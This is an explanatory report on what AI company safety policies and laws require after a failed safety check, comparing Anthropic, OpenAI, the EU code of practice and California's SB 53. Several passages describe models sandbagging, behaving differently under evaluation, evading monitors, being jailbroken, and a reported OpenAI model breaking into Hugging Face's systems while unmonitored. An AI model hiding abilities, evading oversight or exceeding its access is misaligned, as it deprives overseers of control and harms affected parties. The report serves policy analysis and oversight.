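# What AI safety assessments say must happen after a failed check

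## What a failed safety check is and what can follow it

AI safety assessment is the testing and review of AI systems for their potential to cause serious harm. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI assess their most capable models before release and often during training, and government institutes and outside specialists also assess some of them. Many large developers publish a safety policy that describes their approach to severe risks, and report the test results for each new model in a system card.

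A check fails when its result falls on the wrong side of a limit, or when the result doesn't show that the system stayed within the limit. A consequence rule is a statement, written before the test, of what must happen if the check fails. The timing matters because once the result is in, the people deciding how to respond also know what they would lose from a delay.

### Four kinds of failure

Safety policies deal mainly with the discovery of a dangerous capability. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes one such threshold in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches it by succeeding half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

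A model fails this kind of check by performing well. Unlike a car that fails a crash test, a model that crosses a hacking threshold may be the best one the company has ever built. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for under $50 a run. A bank's security team would pay for the same ability. Similarly, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that research skills that speed up drug discovery could also make biological weapons easier to develop.

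Developers often want to keep the capability that made a model fail a check and build safeguards around it. The Frontier Model Forum describes two limits applied in sequence. If a model crosses the first, a capability threshold, the developer judges whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough for release or further training. A model can therefore fail the first check, pass the second and be released.

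A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Different prompting, extra training or better tools can bring out abilities that a test missed, so the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on rules of this kind, recommends giving experienced researchers the time to get the best performance they can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a model might also conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores can mislead too, if the model has memorised similar tasks.

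An alignment test measures whether a model behaves as intended, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. A bad result means the model misbehaved, but a good result is harder to trust. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation. Any repair is open to the same doubt, since further training may remove the behaviour or only the signs of it. METR's example framework advises developers not to train a model's written reasoning directly to look aligned, because the reasoning may then stop reflecting what the model is doing.

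Safeguards can also fail while the underlying model stays the same. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. A jailbreak is a pattern of dialogue that defeats these defences, and a red team attacks the safeguards to find jailbreaks. The limit includes how hard the team must try. For biological and chemical weapons, METR's framework calls for thousands of hours of attack without the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across harmful requests. Computer security is also a safeguard, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to undo its refusal training, as the Carnegie Endowment primer explains. The model's earlier resistance to jailbreaks would then no longer matter.

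A check also counts as failed if it produces no usable answer, because the developer skipped it, ran out of time or got an ambiguous result. Bengio and colleagues write that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and they want developers to carry the burden of proof. In line with this, the makers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached the biological threshold, and METR reports that they put the corresponding safeguards in place.

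METR (2024) had earlier favoured a cheaper response to a first warning, which was to pause and build more thorough tests before spending heavily on a risk that might not exist. It also recognised the danger that a developer under pressure could easily design the new tests to give the result it wants.

### What can follow

The strongest consequence is a halt, which means stopping training, internal use or release, in whole or in part. Which of these must stop depends on the failure. In an illustration from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early guide to such rules, a developer that cannot stop users from getting bioweapons help from a model must withhold it from everyone, including its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the weights from theft must also avoid building further models with that ability until its security improves, since cancelling the public launch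 would not prevent theft.

With a restriction, the developer releases the model on narrower terms. In METR's example framework, customers must prove their identity to use advanced hacking abilities, and the developer can send everyone else's hacking requests to a weaker model. Remediation means repairing the system or its safeguards and then running a new test. It works best for broken safeguards, because the red team can attack the repaired version in the same way as the original.

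Escalation passes the result to a more senior or outside decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. Escalation alone does not change the model, and a rule that ends with "refer to the board" does not specify what happens next. Under a disclosure-only rule, the developer publishes the result or reports it to an authority, and continues as before.

Sometimes nothing follows a failed check. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that xAI's thresholds had no binding effect because xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

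Many rules combine several of these responses. For example, a developer might hold back a release, refer the result to a committee, repair the safeguards and test again.

### The parts of a consequence rule

A complete rule has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Which result or event brings the rule into force |
| Default action | What happens if nobody makes any further decision |
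| Decision-maker | Who confirms the failure, and who may depart from the default |
| Deadline | How soon the action must start |
| Exit condition | What the developer must show before halted work may resume |
| Exception clause | When the decision-maker may set the consequence aside |
| Record | What the developer writes down, and who may read it |

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about red lines, thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed on whether red lines would work. One former researcher at a leading lab called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters thought they were hard to specify. A benchmark score is easy to check, but the more exactly a rule specifies one, the less closely it may track the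 danger it is meant to detect. A vaguer rule tracks the danger more closely but leaves more room to dispute whether the threshold has been crossed.

Safety policies tend to use weak wording for the default action and the decision-maker. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' policies and found phrases such as "may consider" attached to steps as serious as pausing development, often with no clear statement of who had the final say. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. A missing deadline also weakens a commitment, because staff can keep using a model internally for as long as the review lasts.

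People who write rules for a pause can easily forget to say what would end it, because they are thinking about when to stop. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided other leading companies stopped too. The Future of Life Institute objected that these proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

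Exception clauses mostly concern competitors. A halt may make matters worse if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, so the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an escape clause for cases where a developer outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model. METR's 2023 guide sets stricter conditions. The developer must first have exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, including pressing for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. This requirement is presumably meant to discourage developers from invoking the clause lightly.

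The record lets outsiders see whether the other six parts worked. It has to cover changes to the rule as well as test results. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company revises its policy without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the revision is sensible or weakens the policy.

### One result under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its new model on 50 eight-hour hacking challenges three weeks before a planned release. The limit is a 50% success rate, and the model solves 27, or 54%. With so few challenges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the limit. The safeguards meant for this level of ability are not ready. A competitor's model, already on sale, solves 30 of the same 50 challenges.

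Suppose the rule reads: "If the model solves half or more of the challenges, we will not release it until the required safeguards are in place and an outside red team has failed to break them." The release slips. Nobody has to weigh anything, and the confidence interval is irrelevant because the trigger is the score itself. That cuts both ways. Had the model solved 23, the rule would have let it through, although the interval would then have run from about 32% to 60% and the developer could not have shown that the true rate was below half. A stricter trigger would demand that proof. (Drug trials have long experience with statistical stopping limits, which a later section takes up.)

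A second developer has written, "If the model solves half or more, only customers with a verified identity may use it for hacking tasks." The developer releases the model on the planned day if engineers can build the identity check in three weeks, and most customers notice no difference.

The third rule is: "If the model reaches the threshold, the safety committee will consider appropriate measures in light of marginal risk." Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already cause. The committee could do nothing and still comply with this rule by observing that the interval dips below 50%, or that anyone can already buy a better hacking assistant. Over time, considering marginal risk can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep," in which each developer measures its model against the last one released and many small increases in risk add up to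 a large one.

The fourth rule is "We will report all hacking results in the system card." Under this rule, the developer releases the model unchanged and reports the 54% result in a table.

### Where the idea came from

Promises of this kind date from the autumn of 2023. Anthropic published its first safety policy on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them exceeds its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general guide. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since both could agree to stop if tests found the danger and to continue if they did not. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient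 and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

In October 2023, Bengio and colleagues called on major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, specifying the safety measures they would take if specific red-line capabilities were found in their systems. They wanted these commitments to be independently scrutinized and to apply until regulation was complete. The Carnegie Endowment primer later gave the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes such commitments as a key part of company policies.

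Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul, where Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government said 16 companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The strongest commitment covers the case where no protection is good enough. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the AGORA policy archive).

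As a consequence rule, that sentence specifies a strong default action but little else. It sets no deadline. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is low enough. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of these policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

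## Finding what company safety policies require after a failure

Anthropic keeps most of its rules on what must happen after a failed check in one document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in December. OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. The main one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and matches dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

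In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by early December. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 thresholds to classify the company's model Astra. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company's framework for training runs as still in progress.

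### Anthropic publishes its reasoning and promises few delays

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic scientific training make known kinds of these weapons, and the higher one if it lets a well-funded team create new kinds without recruiting a world-leading specialist. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and capacity for deception that they could plausibly sabotage important work. The fourth covers AI that automates research.

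For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans and makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher weapons threshold, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't significantly help attackers, even if they steal it. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4, a demanding level on the security scale of RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of dangerous request and to advise governments on detecting such threats early. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

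When a model crosses a threshold, the main requirement is a published analysis. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It must state whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds, whether its safeguards meet the recommended standard, and, if it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, why. Outside a few competitive situations, Anthropic does not have to delay anything if its safeguards fall short of that standard.

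Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use could pose sabotage or research-automation risks well above those it has already analysed publicly. Staff can keep using the model in the meantime. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, it must publish an analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report.

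The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. (The trust is a body of outside trustees that can appoint members of Anthropic's board.)

When marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation.

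Suppose a model crosses the higher weapons threshold and its safeguards fall short of the recommended standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a release themselves if they concluded that the medical benefits outweighed the danger. If their case rested on a competitor already selling a similar model, they would need the agreement of both bodies. This extra check is sensible, since a company can nearly always find a competitor to point to. Its weakness is the phrase "a major role". The policy gives the officer the job of interpreting that phrase, so the officer presumably has a large say in whether the two of them can decide alone.

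Appendix A contains the only firm promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

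Anthropic makes different promises for different competitive situations:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
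- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. The promises also don't cover a model that crosses a weapons threshold but not the research one. In the first situation they do cover, a halt can end either because the developer has made the model safe enough or because a competitor has caught up. Anyone copying this wording should decide whether they want a halt to end for the second reason.

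Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report but cannot block a release. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, and must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report.

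### OpenAI links safeguards to High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas and sets two levels, High and Critical, in each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

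| Area | Ability that counts as High | What OpenAI requires at High | Ability that counts as Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Giving novices meaningful help to make known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the full production cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or inventing and carrying out new attacks from a general goal |
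| AI self-improvement | Having the effect of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automating AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a High model, because someone could steal the model before release. Misuse safeguards can wait until outsiders get access. For cybersecurity, the company also needs safeguards against the model itself before staff use it on a large scale, since a model that can hack could get around the monitoring meant to contain it.

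At the Critical level, the rule in all three areas is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is one of the plainest default actions in any of these documents, but its exit condition is odd because, read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt by writing down the standards. The framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so writing them down is presumably not enough. OpenAI did not include the standards in the 2025 text. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level in September 2026, apparently before the update.

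Suppose OpenAI had built the hypothetical hacking model from the previous section, which solved 54% of the challenges, and had set 50% as what it calls an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached High. Staff would include the score in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges all the evidence together. The group could conclude that the model has reached High, or ask for deeper tests such as work with human experts. Because the group looks beyond the score, it could catch a dangerous model that scored only 46%, but it could also explain away a score of 54%.

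If the group concludes that the model is High, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. The group can then find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more evidence about them, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm".

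The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which explicitly includes accepting any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group if it is slow to act. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary.

Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but the chief executive decides what is sufficient. If the chief executive released a model against the group's advice, an outsider would struggle to show that this broke the rule. A breach would be easier to show if OpenAI had promised not to release a model without the group's consent, because anyone with access to the record could check whether the group had consented.

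The hacking model's 54% score, however, would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds, because none of them is specifically about hacking.

OpenAI's exception clause also lets it respond to competitors. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions are stricter than a general permission to consider marginal risk, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require the board's approval. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges ordinary safeguards, so a competitor's model can affect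 the outcome even if no one invokes the exception.

The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. An auditor should ask for the list of conditions, because it amounts to a set of triggers for a new review, written before the company had a reason to avoid one.

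In the document, OpenAI reports taking the precaution of treating a model as past a threshold when tests cannot rule this out, but it does not promise to do so every time.

### Newer rules cover training and internal use

OpenAI's newer rules deal mostly with the period before anyone outside the company has access to a model, when it can already do damage. The August statement introduced a rule for alarms during training. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

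This rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default action. If the people who want to continue are unsure after half an hour, the work stops, so the burden of proof is on them. The phrase "expected to" weakens the rule, because a person still has to stop the work.

In its guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI went further, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

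*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews a training run. The documentation covers the training methods meant to produce good behaviour, the containment of the model and the monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

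Giving each reviewer a veto is a much stronger safeguard than the advisory role in the Preparedness Framework, because one unconvinced reviewer can stop the work even if all the others disagree. But the veto is hard to reconcile with the framework's statement that the chief executive makes all final decisions, and the promised revision will need to make clear which rule takes precedence.

Two other provisions apply during a run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case, staff must start a plan to pause every affected run. Few consequence rules cover what happens when the reason for approving a run stops being true partway through. However, OpenAI was reportedly still introducing these measures internally and expected to change them.

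OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may halt training or hold back the release.

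The most important evidence differs at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on the model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm, so it keeps the model in an isolated environment and monitors it. Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. For external deployment, OpenAI adds more safety tests and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders.

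The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. OpenAI has built a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reported that the system works even if the researcher's program has no stop function, and that it also stops the output of frontier research jobs if the control system goes down.

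The table sorts all these provisions into the seven parts of a consequence rule.

| Part | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's 2026 rules for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability threshold; for a delay, the research-automation threshold plus a stated competitive situation | A High or Critical capability, judged on all the evidence | A missing or undermined safety case, or an unresolved alert |
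| Default action | Publish an analysis; delay only in the stated situations | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: halt development | Pause the run |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice; the board can reverse | Senior reviewers, each with a veto |
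| Deadline | 30 days to publish on a riskier internal model; none for a halt | None for a halt | 30 minutes to rule out a top-priority alert |
| Exit condition | A strong safety argument or the loss of a significant lead; otherwise, matching competitors' protections | High: sufficient safeguards. Critical: standards specified and risk sufficiently reduced | An approved safety case, or proof that the alert was false |
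| Exception clause | Marginal-risk argument, with approval from the board and trust | Lower safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, with public acknowledgement | Not spelled out |
| Record | Public Risk Report, with the existence of any cuts disclosed | Internal record of advice and decision; public results for major releases | Published findings on serious misalignment incidents |

### A failed alignment test rarely has a fixed consequence

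Neither Anthropic's policy nor the Preparedness Framework has a rule that stops a release when a test finds, for example, that a model lies to users about whether it has finished a task.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold is based on whether a model is in a position to do harm, which depends on whether people rely heavily on it, whether it has access to sensitive assets, and whether it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage if something directed it to. Honesty is not one of the criteria, so a perfectly honest model could cross the threshold, and one that often lies might not if it has little access. Once a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage. Evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people can be part of that argument, as can monitoring, limits on access, and proof that the model lacks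 the skill to carry out sabotage.

The lying result would therefore weaken the argument but not defeat it. Anthropic would have to include the relevant test results in its Risk Report, and could respond to them by citing its monitoring. Anthropic warns that it can't guarantee always meeting the recommended standard, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

OpenAI's framework works similarly. It requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model has a High or Critical capability. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims: the model cannot carry out the harm by itself, it applies human values reliably, it follows instructions reliably, human and AI overseers would catch it, and the system's design leaves it no means to act. Poor results on honesty tests would undermine the claim about values, but OpenAI could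 still release the model by relying on oversight or containment.

This flexibility has a good justification. A pass on an alignment test is weak evidence, so a developer that stops relying on passes and builds better containment has probably made the system safer. But the flexibility also means that a bad result doesn't trigger any definite response. The values claim requires "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming but sets no numerical threshold.

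Sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during tests, is a partial exception. OpenAI must either find a way to draw those abilities out or assume a conservative upper bound on them. The assumed ability could then put the model above a High or Critical threshold and trigger the consequences of crossing it. The policy states no such effect for deception about whether a task is finished. If OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model tends to undermine safeguards, it also requires the safeguards to withstand that tendency.

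OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a range of test methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring cannot rule out that the model is evading human control. These tiers again describe what a model can do. OpenAI calls most of the scale exploratory.

OpenAI's review before internal deployment comes closest to a rule for what must happen after a failed alignment test, because OpenAI tests the model's behaviour there and can refuse to move it to the next stage. The rule that triggers a plan for a pause when a safety case is undermined could also apply, if the case relied on the model's honesty. Neither can determine what happens after a failure unless someone has written down beforehand how much misbehaviour is too much.

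### What comparisons of the policies can show

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all set capability thresholds in their safety policies, as METR found in its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies. The policies of xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more than most on numerical benchmarks, but the Future of Life Institute found no consequence attached to xAI's benchmarks.

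METR listed elements that a safety policy might contain and recorded which policies contain them. Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, while fewer have conditions for halting deployment or development. These figures describe the policies as of late 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and others later weakened their pledges to pause, so a company's current policy is a better basis for judging it than an older table.

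A yes-or-no count also treats very different promises as the same. METR defined a condition for halting development as a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. OpenAI's rule for Critical models fits this definition well. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead might also count, although it lapses when a competitor catches up. Because the definition concerns capabilities, a policy could satisfy it without mentioning failed alignment tests.

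Grading a policy's wording can expose weak promises, such as those Stelling and colleagues found, but two equally clear policies can differ in who may set a result aside. The Preparedness Framework puts its strict halt rule and the chief executive's authority over final decisions in different parts of the document, so a grader who scores them separately could give both good marks.

Scores can also be too low. The Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If a strict rule appeared only in the fuller document, a grader who had only the summary would give no credit for it.

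The larger limit is that reading a policy cannot show whether people follow it. OpenAI had monitoring for its models before the Hugging Face breach, but it was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Studying the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have revealed that gap. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Such a review could establish that the right people approved a release, but it does not cover whether their decision was right.

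## Finding what laws and official rules require after a failure

A company can rewrite its own safety policy. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, and no regulator had to approve the change. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's main reason was fear of falling behind less careful competitors.

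A law that stopped every developer at the same point would answer this objection, but few laws come close. Some require a developer to follow whatever rule it has set itself, and others only require it to publish the result. A reader can classify a law by what the developer must do after a bad result (stop, withdraw, correct, report or publish) and by which official can act if the developer doesn't comply.

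### In the EU, developers may proceed only if the risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from these models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives developers one way to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that covers severe risks. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

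Signatories run light tests at set points during development, such as after a given amount of training, and a full risk assessment before release. Under Measure 4.2, they "will only proceed with" developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or if a signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing.

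This rule is better designed than most company policies. It covers training and internal use as well as release, and it applies to failures that a developer can foresee. To resume, the developer has to go back through the whole assessment, reusing only the parts that are still valid. A repair that fixes one problem and causes another should therefore not pass.

The weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to write down its criteria in advance, justify them, and describe the safeguards each level of risk would require. It must also leave a safety margin, for example in case testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. In the earlier hypothetical hacking test, a developer whose model scored 46% would have to explain why that was far enough below the 50% limit. But Measure 4.2 would not have stopped it from choosing a limit of 80%.

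The developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is due by the day of release. It gives the developer's reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if the company has sent an interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The code doesn't require the office to approve a model before release, so customers could be using one for three weeks before officials see the full evidence.

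A developer must update the report if something materially undermines the reasons in it. Near misses count, including those that involve a similar model, so an accident at one company may require its competitors to reopen their assessments. If the developer deliberately changes a model, for instance through further training, it must finish the reassessment before customers get the new version. The code's suggested deadline for other updates is only "a reasonable amount of time", and the existing version can presumably stay on sale in the meantime.

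Measure 4.2 contains no exception for developers whose competitors have weaker safeguards. The code does exempt a model from its security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption also relies on a marginal-risk argument, but an outsider can check it much more easily than a company's claim that its release is harmless because of a competitor's product.

The code relies on the AI Act for its legal force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

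Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

Whether the Commission can use these powers well depends on its staff. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that the office constantly faced urgent deadlines. An understaffed office would struggle to challenge a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable, since the developer ran the tests and knows the model far better.

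### American state laws hold developers to their own policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law applies this term to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the statutory definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers development, storage and use, so an unreleased model can also pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

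SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its capability thresholds, how the developer chooses safeguards in light of its assessments, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use. The developer sets the thresholds and decides what follows when a model crosses one. The law then requires only what the developer committed to in the framework, whether that is to halt or just to consider halting.

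The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company the law covers, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

SB 53 still achieves something, because it turns a clear promise into a legal duty. California could sue OpenAI, for example, for breaking the deployment rule in its Frontier Governance Framework. (A later section takes up complaints that OpenAI has broken SB 53.)

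The same feature gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic noticed a related problem in its old policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. State enforcement of such a policy strengthens that incentive.

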